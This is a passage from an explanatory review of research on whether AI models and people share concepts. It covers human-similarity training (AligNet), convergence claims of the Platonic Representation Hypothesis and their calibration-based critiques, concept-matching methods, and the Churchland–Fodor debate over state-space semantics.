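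The models were worst at broad comparisons. ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which resemble them in texture, colour or background. Training a classifier to tell lizards from other things does little to place lizards closer to owls than to leaves.

The obvious remedy is to train the models directly on the THINGS choices. But as Lampinen and Greff explain, powerful models immediately overfit when trained this way, and they forget many of their earlier skills. There may be millions of choices, but they involve fewer than 2,000 pictures, and a large network can fit those pictures without learning anything that carries over to others. The researchers got around this in three steps:

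1. *They made a teacher.* They froze a large model called SigLIP, which had learned to match pictures with text, and trained only a linear layer on top of it. A penalty kept this layer from disturbing which pictures were close neighbours. Instead of people's individual answers, the training target was an estimate of how their answers would be spread over the three options. This raised the model's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%.

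2. *The teacher produced more judgements.* The researchers sorted about 1.3 million photographs into 500 clusters of pictures that the teacher represented similarly. They then drew 10 million triplets, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each. They call this dataset AligNet.

3. *Other models learned from it.* These "students" trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

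The first step changes a large model in roughly the way the reweighting changed the fox and cat example. In the third step, every part of the students can change because they now train on a million pictures instead of 1,854. But no person judged the AligNet triplets, so the students also learn the teacher's mistakes.

### How much came from people?

To test the students, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people, with five people judging each triplet. Some triplets in this dataset, *Levels*, contain three different kinds of thing, some contain three pictures from one category, and some contain two pictures from one category and one from another. The table shows how often two of the models picked the same image as most of the five people. The scores come from a preprint with the same title, by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024). The fourth column shows a control in which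 the teacher skipped the first step and so learned nothing from human judgements.

| Triplet | Model | Original | Teacher without human judgements | Full method | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different kinds | ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| | DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three of one kind | ViT-B | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| | DINOv2 | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 65.9% |
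| Two of a kind | ViT-B | 88.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| | DINOv2 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 93.5% | 89.2% |

ViT-B's score on the broad triplets rose by 32 percentage points, the largest gain in the table. But it gained 20 of those points from a teacher that had not been adapted to the THINGS judgements, so most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model and from how the triplets were chosen. DINOv2 is better evidence that the human judgements mattered, because its score fell when it learned from the unadapted teacher and rose by 11 points when it learned from the adapted one. When people judged triplets on which an aligned model and a control model disagreed, every participant sided with the aligned model more often.

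The training also improved the models at tasks unrelated to picking the odd one out. In one test, a model had to learn each category from a single labelled picture. Across ten sets of pictures and four models, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases, and DINOv2's accuracy at recognizing pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that people recognize but models tend to get wrong, scores rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The models also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures.

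These gains make it less likely that the students learned only a trick for the odd-one-out task. A model that places lizards near other animals can learn something about owls from one picture of a lizard labeled "animal". The placement affects which new things the model puts in the same category, which is a small part of having a concept.

The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, which picture was least like the others. They report that it did worse than the aligned students. Even without their training, though, it matched the majority on 61.3% of the broad triplets, close to the 61.9% on which an average person matched the majority of the other participants.

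### What language supplies

A model can come fairly close to people's choices without seeing any pictures. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave the language model LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it produce the word. They took the internal state from which it predicted "moon" as its representation of the moon. With enough worked examples in the prompt, these representations predicted 52.4% of people's choices in THINGS, about the same as DINOv2's original score. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, predicted 43.5%. The people were looking at photographs, so much of the knowledge they used to compare the objects must also be available in text.

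In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked at which parts of a concept are missing from text. They used people's ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Some scales concerned emotion or general properties, such as how exciting or concrete a thing is. Others concerned the senses ("How much do you experience 'flower' by smelling?") or movement with a particular part of the body.

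The researchers asked four models for the same ratings. They then checked whether a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's ratings would. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model's match was worse.

| Scales | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 on emotion and general properties | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 on the senses | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
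| 5 on movement | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, and they never reached the human level on the senses or movement. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision, and how closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in that advantage. The researchers take this as a sign that training on images helped.

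Gemini's results cast doubt on that, because it had also trained on images but matched people on none of the sensory scales, including the visual one. The companies also changed much more than the training images from one model to the next. The evidence that these text-only models lacked something is stronger than the evidence that images supplied it. All four models are now old, so the counts don't show how current ones would do.

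The ratings may also measure only what a model knows about people's reports. The prompt for the excitement scale asked how exciting "human beings think each word is". A model could answer this perfectly from such knowledge, just as someone who has never smelled a rose may know that other people like the smell. People have long disputed whether that person has the full concept of a rose, and agreement in ratings can't settle the dispute.

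### The same choice for different reasons

In the fox example, people and models chose differently because they gave different weights to the same features. They can also make the same choice for different reasons. Given two red fire engines and a grey pigeon, a system that compared kinds and one that compared colours would both pick the pigeon as the odd one out.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for such cases. They used the THINGS choices and 20 million choices computed from VGG-16, an older image classifier. For each set of choices, they searched for a small number of dimensions that could predict it. Each object scored zero or more on every dimension, and most of its scores were close to zero. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

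Two raters who didn't know which dimensions came from people then labelled each one. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as being an animal or being related to food. Far more of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, such as being round or green, or mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from pictures with captions.

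The overall similarity between people and VGG-16, measured by RSA, was 0.55. This number doesn't show which dimensions match. The closest pairs of dimensions had correlations as high as 0.80, but even dimensions that looked the same could cover different things. One of the network's dimensions seemed to mean "animal", yet some animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high, presumably because animals often appear behind them in photographs.

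Before comparing the dimensions, the researchers had tried the usual ways of checking what a dimension means: highlighting the parts of a picture that raised its score, and generating new pictures to make the score as high as possible. The results fitted the labels. Only comparing the model's scores with people's scores on the same pictures revealed the mismatch over cages. A picture of an empty cage is a useful test because it shows something that often appears with animals, but no animal.

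The researchers also worked out which dimension mattered most for each choice. People and the network made a sizable share of the same choices based on different dimensions. Repeating this analysis on the aligned students would be useful. Their scores suggest that they should rely more on meaning than VGG-16 does, but a higher score could also come from a better mixture of visual cues.

### What similarity leaves open

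Even if a model and a person agreed on every triplet for the same reasons, they could still draw the boundaries of their categories in different places. Two people might see four vessels that differ only in width, at 6, 7, 9 and 13 centimetres. One calls the three narrowest cups and the widest a bowl, while the other calls only the two narrowest cups. If both judge similarity by width, they will agree on all four possible triplets but disagree about whether the 9-centimetre vessel is a cup, and so about how many cups there are.

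Counting depends on individuation, which is deciding what counts as one object, as well as on category boundaries. Each picture in THINGS stands for one object, so a model judging similarity between them doesn't have to make that decision. A four-year-old and an adult would both say that a broken fork is more like a whole fork than like a banana, but the child may count the broken fork as two forks. Training on more triplets of the same kind would not teach a model to count forks as adults do.

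Similarity also depends on why someone is comparing things. A whale is like a salmon to someone painting the sea and like a cow to someone studying lungs. The method above gives each pair of pictures one fixed similarity, regardless of the third picture or the purpose. Muttenthaler and colleagues list this neglect of context among their method's limitations.

### Which people?

People judge similarity differently from one another, which makes matching their judgments a less clear goal. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 Americans about common animals or well-known politicians. Each participant got one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. Their answers were fairly stable, so the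 researchers could look for stable differences between people.

A statistical model grouped people who gave similar answers, adding another group only if that explained the answers much better. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was between about 14% and 70%, depending on the animal, and between 13% and 33% for politicians. A second experiment, with 1,000 other people and questions such as whether a seal is graceful, gave similar numbers of groups.

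The researchers also report an average agreement of 50% between people, with a low of 33% for one word. These figures can't be simple agreement, because when a question has two possible answers, random pairs of people must agree at least about half the time, however the population is split. The groups are a better guide to how much people differ.

Participants also guessed, for each answer, how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They typically guessed about two thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their guesses rose only for questions on which nearly everyone agreed. So people tend to assume that others share their view of a finch or a president, even when few do.

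Marti and colleagues may overstate the difference between the groups when they describe them as different concepts that share a word. Two people who disagree about whether a seal is graceful will usually point to the same animals when asked for seals, count the same number of them and expect them all to swim. By the definition of a concept used here, they share most of the concept of a seal but differ in some of what they associate with it.

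However, if two people can disagree about similarity and still share a concept, then similarity judgements are an imprecise guide to concepts, and a model that agrees with people about similarity may not share their concepts. Taking the aligned students' scores as proof of shared concepts would also mean accepting that people often lack shared concepts of ordinary animals.

"Aligned with humans" can therefore mean different things. The AligNet students match the majority, and on two of the three kinds of triplet they do so more often than an average participant does. A less demanding goal is for a model to differ from people no more than they differ from one another, which is the comparison Xu, Peng and colleagues made with their word ratings. This resembles Rane and colleagues' proposal that human-level understanding should be the minimum. A model could also learn to match one particular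 person, which might be more useful to a birdwatcher sorting photographs of finches.

Muttenthaler and colleagues partly represented disagreement by training on probabilities. After the training, the students' uncertainty about the broad triplets correlated at about 0.5 with how long people took to answer, whereas before it had hardly correlated at all. But if people split 60 to 40 over a triplet, the training target is the same whether everyone is unsure or one group is certain of one answer and another group is certain of the other. People took longer over the triplets they disagreed about, so some of the disagreement is probably hesitation. The consistency of Marti and colleagues' participants suggests that much of the rest comes from lasting differences between people, which a single set of probabilities can't represent.

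To learn those differences, a model would need data that records which person gave each answer. It could then estimate how many people would share a user's view of a word, which the participants were bad at guessing.

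## Do separately trained AI models hold the same concepts?

Two AI models may have much less in common than two people, who grow up in the same world with similar eyes. One model may have learned only from photographs and the other only from text. If such models arrived at the same concepts, the concepts would probably come from the world rather than the details of training. People learn from that world too, so this would be a reason to hope that models come to share human concepts without anyone teaching them.

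### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and a network that learns to model them well enough comes to represent the things that cast them.

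To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to one model and the captions to the other. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures whose representations were closest to it, did the same for its caption, and counted how many items were on both lists. The average over all pictures is the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*:

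$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the two models. If three of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a lighthouse have captions among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, the lighthouse scores 0.3. Two unrelated models would average $k/(n-1)$, which is just under 0.01 here.

Language models that were better at predicting text had higher similarity scores with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that scored higher with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more of 19 standard tasks were more similar to one another.

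However, the highest score between vision and language was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with most of the differences still unexplained. They also report that CKA, the score based on full tables of similarities, showed only a very weak trend. They preferred nearest neighbours because CKA also counts the similarity between a model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and that similarity may not matter much.

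Like RSA, though, the nearest-neighbour score can fail to detect a reversed order. If the black areas of the four cards with one to four dots are reversed, so that the card with the fewest dots has the most black, every card keeps the same two nearest neighbours. With $k = 2$, the counting system and the area system therefore score a perfect 1.0, even though they disagree in every pair about which card has more.

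### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, an argument that *Contravariance Theory* also relies on. Second, if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to come close to it. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency grows with network size.

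The third reason could just as well lead networks to converge on a shortcut. The networks that classified pictures by a single pixel had found a very simple solution that had nothing to do with ships or dogs. So the case for convergence on reality depends mostly on the first reason, and on the tasks being varied enough that no shortcut works for all of them.

The researchers also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. They consider networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. At best, such a network makes the dot product of two representations equal, apart from a constant, to their *pointwise mutual information*:

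$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose dogs appear in 2% of all scenes but in 20% of scenes with a leash. The ratio is 10, and the pointwise mutual information is its natural logarithm, about 2.3. Because every scene has one picture and one description, the ratio is the same in the pictures as in the text, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same table of similarities.

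Research on colour offers some support for this. Researchers arranged colours by how often they occurred near each other in small photographs, and the layout roughly matched the one people perceive. The layout from language models also roughly matched it.

Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, no picture can express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Another problem would remain even in the ideal world, because a rabbit and its undetached parts always occur together and so have the same statistics with everything else. Even if two models shared the whole table of statistics, it wouldn't determine what either of them treats as one rabbit.

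*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection, using what philosophers call the *disjunction problem*. If an internal state responds to dogs and also to foxes in poor light, it might stand for "dog" and respond to the foxes by mistake, or it might stand for "dog or badly lit fox" and make no mistake. Comparing which inputs activate the state in two models can't settle which of these it stands for, because both models may respond to badly lit foxes.

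### How size raises the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) raised a more practical objection in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found two ways that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are no more alike.

*Width*, the number of units in a layer, is one factor that can inflate CKA scores. Two sets of random, unrelated representations should score zero, but in practice their score rises roughly with the number of units divided by the number of inputs. When there are many units and few inputs, some patterns match by chance. In the comparisons that Huh and colleagues made, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8.

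The other is *depth*, the number of layers. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model should match which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances for a lucky match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by finding out how well the models score when there is nothing to match. They shuffle the pairing, so that the lighthouse goes with the caption of a trumpet, and calculate the score again. After 200 shuffles, they take as a threshold $\tau$ a value that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score measures how far the real score $s$ rises above it:

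$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. Both have a calibrated score of 0.14, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from size. If the researchers report the best match among many layers, they also take the best match after each shuffle.

They then repeated the original test on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's ability.

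| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The whole arrangement, after rotating one to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to each other | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Similarities between nearest neighbours only | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

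The researchers conclude that evidence for global convergence largely disappears, while evidence for local convergence remains. Their claim about global convergence is a little strong given a correlation of 0.45, but that correlation is weak evidence either way because the test used only about a dozen language models from three families. The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared language models with video models, though neighbour agreement rose clearly only with the larger video models.

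Agreement on nearest neighbours survives the correction for chance partly because there was little inflation to remove. The chance score is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on how many units a model has. This explains why the measure is reliable but not why models agree on neighbours, which Gröger and colleagues call the key open question. A plausible answer is that many tasks reward a model for placing one orange near another, while few depend on exactly how far oranges are from Bill Gates.

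Even among close neighbours, the models didn't agree on distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that models converge only on which things are near each other. They present it as a refinement of the original hypothesis, because models with the same distances would also have the same neighbours. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the argument about the ideal world implies matching distances, which the neighbour score doesn't measure. The remaining evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the mathematics does.

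Shuffling doesn't remove every kind of uninformative similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. Networks with random weights can also preserve some of the structure of their inputs, so two of them may both represent sentences that share words as similar. Calibrating against shuffled pairs wouldn't remove this similarity, because it depends on the correct pairing. This is less of a concern when one model gets pictures and the other gets text.

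### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) asked whether the models would still agree on neighbours if they had more pictures to choose from. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car or even another kind of vehicle. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices don't match even though both are reasonable.

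The researchers kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the set of possible neighbours. When that set grew to 15 million, the score for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one.

The number of candidates alone can't explain the drop. With 15 million candidates, a tiny difference can change which ten are nearest, but pairs of models that both used pictures, or both used text, stayed about as similar when the researchers enlarged their sets in the same way.

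The score of 0.008 is still far above chance. The paper puts it at about 800 times chance, but picking ten neighbours at random from 15 million would give a score of about 0.0000007, which makes 0.008 roughly 12,000 times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score this low is a sign of partial agreement rather than convergence, even if it is many times chance.

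Agreement stayed stable when they enlarged the neighbourhood along with the set, so that it always contained the nearest 1%. They infer that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the things within each category differently. They think the "local" agreement that survived calibration in the EPFL result was also fairly coarse, because the ten nearest out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set.

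They also found that the upward trend flattens for newer language models and is much weaker with a million pictures than with 1,024. These findings count more directly against the hypothesis than the low scores do, because the hypothesis is about the direction in which models are changing.

The low scores don't prove that the models have different concepts. Someone sorting photographs of cars might group them by pose, but would have to sort captions by make, because captions rarely mention pose. The two arrangements would put different cars close together, even though one person with one set of concepts made both.

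Huh and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expected that a caption with less information than its picture would limit how well the two could align, and they found that longer, more detailed captions raised the alignment score. Koepke and colleagues report that richer captions still don't produce fine-grained agreement.

In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, accepts that the issue is far from settled. But he finds cases of convergence more compelling than cases without it, because "the endeavor of science is to find the universals". Alexei Efros, who advised three of the paper's four authors and co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*, thinks the differences are more revealing. As an example, he notes that people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

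Isola's preference makes sense for choosing research projects but is less convincing as a way to weigh evidence, since nobody can tell how common convergence is by looking mainly at cases where it occurs. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) quotes Maria Brbić, who led the calibration work there, calling the MIT group's response "very constructive". Both groups trust nearest neighbours more than CKA, so they are closer than the names of their hypotheses suggest.

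### Dogs, cars and spare neurons

Broad categories can also dominate a CKA score. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026), based on winning entries in a competition at the ICLR 2026 workshop on representational alignment, argues that the score doesn't separate agreement about categories from agreement about individual pictures.

A small example shows how much these can differ. Suppose two networks, A and B, are given four pictures of dogs and four of cars. Each group has one picture for each combination of large or small and dark or pale. Both networks represent a picture by two values. The first value is 3 for dogs and −3 for cars in both networks. The second value is 1 for large things and −1 for small ones in network A, but 1 for dark things and −1 for pale ones in network B.

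The CKA score is 0.99 on all eight pictures but 0 on the four dogs alone, because one network distinguishes the dogs only by size and the other only by colour. The high score correctly reflects that both networks separate dogs from cars, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how they represent any particular dog.

The paper reports this kind of pattern in real vision models. When the images were all of dog breeds, differences between architectures appeared that a mixture of categories had hidden. Across the mixture, the models with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA scores, whereas Huh and colleagues expected larger models to be more alike. The paper attributes this to small models having room only for the category information that any competent classifier needs. If that's right, small models can be alike for a reason that has little to do with a shared picture of reality.

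In the digit classifiers of Bertram and colleagues, RSA and CKA did not detect a large change in how the hidden units divided up the work. In one layer, a measure of how strongly units that favour the same digit connect to one another rose from 0.277 to 0.501. As the researchers increased the pressure on units to specialize, their measure of organization fell as low as 0.28, where 1 would mean no change. RSA and CKA stayed above 0.93 up to the moderate level of pressure used in the main comparison.

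Bertram and colleagues also took recordings from the retinas and visual areas of mice and compared small groups of neurons with the full population. A random 5% of the neurons was enough for RSA and CKA scores close to the maximum. Groups of neurons with similar functions also scored nearly as high as groups that covered the whole range of functions. For one set of recordings, however, a simple classifier was right 80% of the time using responses from the varied group and only 20% using responses from the similar group, which had lost much of the information relevant to the task despite its almost perfect similarity score.

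### Comparing one concept at a time

Some researchers have tried to find out which concepts two networks share instead of summarizing everything in one number. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, did this for image classifiers. They compare two networks on one category at a time, such as barbells:

1. *Collect pictures.* The researchers take all the pictures that either network classifies as a barbell and cut them into patches, so that a patch is more likely to show just one thing. They run every patch through both networks and record the activations in one layer.

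2. *Extract concepts.* For each network separately, they look for ten directions that can be added together in different amounts to approximate the activations. In symbols, $A\approx UW$, where $A$ contains the activations, each row of $W$ is one direction, and $U$ gives the amount of each direction in each patch. They treat each direction as a concept and interpret it by looking at the patches with the largest amounts.

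3. *Match them.* They train a linear model to predict the first network's amounts from the second network's activations, with a penalty for using many units. The correlation between predicted and actual amounts is the match score for that concept. A low score means that this linear model couldn't find the concept in the second network.

4. *Replace one.* They take the first network's amounts for a single concept, replace them with the predicted ones, rebuild the activations and let the rest of the first network make its decision. To allow for errors in the prediction method itself, they compare the result with a version in which the first network's own activations supplied the predictions.

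Suppose the first network represents a patch as 0.9 of a direction for hands plus 0.4 of a direction for weight plates. If the second network's activations predict only 0.2 for hands, the rebuilt activations contain 0.2 of the hands direction and 0.4 of the weight-plate direction. If the first network then answers "dumbbell" instead of "barbell", the difference between the networks matters to that decision. Setting the amount for hands to zero would instead test how much the first network depends on that concept.

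To check the method, Kondapaneni and colleagues planted a concept by adding a small pink square to some of the bird pictures used to train two copies of a classifier. For one copy, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders (a kind of duck) and on no other birds. For the other, it appeared on half the pictures of every kind of bird, so it was useless for identifying them. Both copies were about 34% accurate after training.

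The first copy had a concept that responded to the pink square, and its match score in the second copy was close to zero. Other concepts still matched well. This method can therefore show where two networks differ, which is encouraging because planted pixels had misled RSA. It was an easy case, though, because the researchers knew what to look for.

In four pairs of ordinary classifiers, most concepts had match scores above 0.6, but a few that contributed a lot to a network's decisions had low scores. In one network, a concept for barbells responded to hands lifting weights. A linear model predicting it from the other network's activations overestimated it in patches that showed weight plates and underestimated it in patches that showed people. Replacing an important concept with a poor prediction tended to change the network's decisions, while replacing an unimportant one had little effect.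 The paper reports these results as trends in scatter plots, without a summary number.

It also warns against judging a match by the top image patches alone, because two concepts can share their ten strongest patches and be unrelated on all the others. The researchers therefore look at patches where the prediction was too high or too low. Similarly, comparing a network's animal dimension with people's revealed that the network's also covered cages.

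### Translating activations and matching features

Many researchers now extract concepts with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of items from a long list, or dictionary. Its encoder computes how much of each item to use, and its decoder adds the items in those amounts to rebuild the original activations. The autoencoder is called *sparse* because it uses only a few items at a time. Each item, usually called a feature, often responds to something people can recognize.

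Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, point out that researchers use "concept alignment" to mean two different things. *Translation* means encoding one network's activations, then using a second network's decoder to produce the activations the second network would have had for the same picture. *Concept consistency* means that the same features become active in both networks, one for one.

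Translation can succeed even when the features don't match. There are more features than a network strictly needs, so different sums of features can give the same result. Suppose a dictionary contains "red", "square" and "red square", and the directions for "red" and "square" add up to the one for "red square". For the same picture, one encoder may output "red" plus "square" while the other outputs "red square". The decoder produces the same activations in both cases.

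The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on three vision models with different objectives, including DINOv2. They scored the results partly by intervening on features learned in one network and checking whether this had the expected effects in another.

| The SAEs learned to | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild each network's own activations | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Rebuild and translate | 0.728 | 0.217 |
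| Rebuild and match features | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Do all three | 0.733 | 0.619 |

Separately trained dictionaries list their features in an arbitrary order, so feature 17 in one has no reason to match feature 17 in the other. The networks could therefore have features in common despite the zero in the first row. In the second and third rows, which are more informative, training for one kind of alignment mostly failed to produce the other. The third row is surprising because exactly matched features would guarantee translation if the decoders also rebuilt the activations exactly. The failure must come from matches that were only approximate.

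A method for comparing networks can also make them look more alike than they are. A *crosscoder* adds the outputs of two encoders and uses the combined list of features for both networks. Dhimoila and colleagues measured a consistency score of 0.794 with the combined list, but 0.000 when they tested each encoder alone. The shared features could be recovered only from the two networks together.

The researchers also tested their alignment scores against people's judgments. Participants saw the pictures that most strongly activated a feature in one network, then chose which of two sets of pictures came from the matching feature in another. The scores reflected something people can see, but the effect was modest. The odds of choosing correctly were 1.5 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for those with poor ones. If people were right 60% of the time with the poor ones, for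 instance, they would be right about 69% of the time with the good ones.

This work assumes a version of the Platonic hypothesis, that separately trained models recover the same space of concepts, and then trains their features to match. It therefore isn't independent evidence for the hypothesis. The framework is more a way to describe what two networks share than a test of whether they had to share it.

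Both methods also treat a concept as a direction, so that a picture can have more or less of it. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) instead defines concepts as curved surfaces in a network's space of representations. Photographs of a chair from every angle, for example, might form a loop that no single direction follows. In a sanity check, this definition worked better than linear ones for comparing concepts. The researchers also compared four vision transformers trained in different ways and found both universal concepts and differences in how each model organized them. More supervision tended to make representations less organized by meaning. If many concepts are curved, a linear method could miss concepts that a network has.

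### A matched direction may not be a concept

If two networks each have a direction that responds to forks, and those directions match almost perfectly, the networks may still have different concepts under the definition used here, or both may lack the concept of a fork.

The match was probably measured on ordinary photographs, where forks usually appear with plates and knives, so both directions could be responding to shiny things beside plates. Testing this would require pictures of forks in a drawer and of plates with no fork, and the two networks would have to agree on those too. The pink square was easy to interpret because the researchers had added it to some birds and not others. Nobody did the same for hands and barbells, so "hands lifting weights" is still a guess about what that direction represents.

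A direction also measures an amount rather than a count of objects, so two small forks might activate it as strongly as one large fork. The two networks' directions would still match perfectly if both networks represented a fork in two pieces as a single patch of fork-like texture, or if both represented it as two forks.

The replacement test shows that a state affects a decision, but only in one network. The second network supplies the predicted amounts, and nobody checks whether it uses the same information in its own decisions. Ships and dogs were still visible in the pictures given to the single-pixel networks, so a linear model might well have found some trace of them in the activations even though the networks' answers depended on the pixel. A fairer test would change the matched direction in both networks and compare the effects.

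Only part of such a test would work on image classifiers, because they output a single label and don't have to count forks or infer anything from a fork's presence. Vision-language models can answer questions about both. Researchers could match a fork feature in two of these models, weaken it in both, and ask each model how many forks are in an image, whether a broken fork still counts as a fork, and whether anyone could eat with it.

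## The philosophers' dispute over whether similar meanings are enough

Comparisons between networks usually measure how similar they are, rather than whether they are the same. Whether similarity is enough for two minds to share a concept is an older question, which philosophers argued about in the 1990s using small neural networks as evidence. Paul Churchland thought it was enough, but Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore thought his notion of similarity depended on the sameness of meaning it was supposed to replace.

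### Concepts as places in a space

Churchland's idea, which he set out in a 1989 book, starts from a network's *hidden units*, those between its input and output. If a network has three of them, each input produces three activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional *state space*. After training, inputs that the network treats alike produce points close together. On the resulting view, which *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience* (Bickle, Mandik and Landreth, 2019) illustrates, each concept is a region of the space with a prototype at its centre.

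This promised a way around an old problem about when two people share a concept. Suppose Ann believes that dogs bark and make good burglar alarms, while Ben believes only that they bark. They have the same concept of a dog if Ann's extra belief is merely about dogs and not part of her concept. But W. V. O. Quine had argued that there is no principled distinction between truths that hold because of what words mean and truths about the world. Without that distinction, it is hard to avoid *semantic holism*, the view that the meaning of each of a person's thoughts depends on the meaning of all the others. Hardly any two people would then have the same concept of anything. If Churchland was right, this mattered less, because Ann's and Ben's concepts could still be in nearly the same place.

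### Same position, different axes

Fodor and Lepore replied in their 1992 book *Holism* that one can compare two positions only if they are in the same space. Suppose Ann's space for faces has axes for nose width and the distance between the eyes, while Ben's has axes for nose width and body weight. The point (0.7, 0.3) is a face with close-set eyes in Ann's space and the face of a light person in Ben's. One can compare the coordinates only if the axes stand for the same properties. Fodor and Lepore called this "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again" (quoted in Laakso and Cottrell's 1998 paper *How Can I Know What You Think?*).

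In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) restate their other worries about the axes. If a concept gets its content from its position along the axes, the axes must get their content from somewhere else, or from another space whose own axes would need content too. Two people's axes are also unlikely to match, because their beliefs differ. Someone who has heard of Guadalajara can place Nebraska about a thousand miles from it, but someone who hasn't lacks that axis. Fodor and Lepore ask how many such differences two people can have before their concepts of Nebraska stop being similar, and they see nothing in the geometry that would answer this.

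### Colours in four codes

Churchland and his critics exchanged replies in 1993 and 1996 without settling the matter. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell then found a way to compare two spaces without matching their axes. They took readings of the light from 627 colour samples and trained small networks to label each sample red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Different networks got the samples in different codes, which the researchers likened to the senses of different species:

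- *Real*: 12 numbers between 0 and 1, each for the light at one wavelength.
- *Binary*: the same readings as a string of 96 zeros and ones.
- *Gaussian*: each reading as a bump of activation spread over five units.
- *Sequential*: no reading of the light at all, only the sample's place in the list. Sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5).

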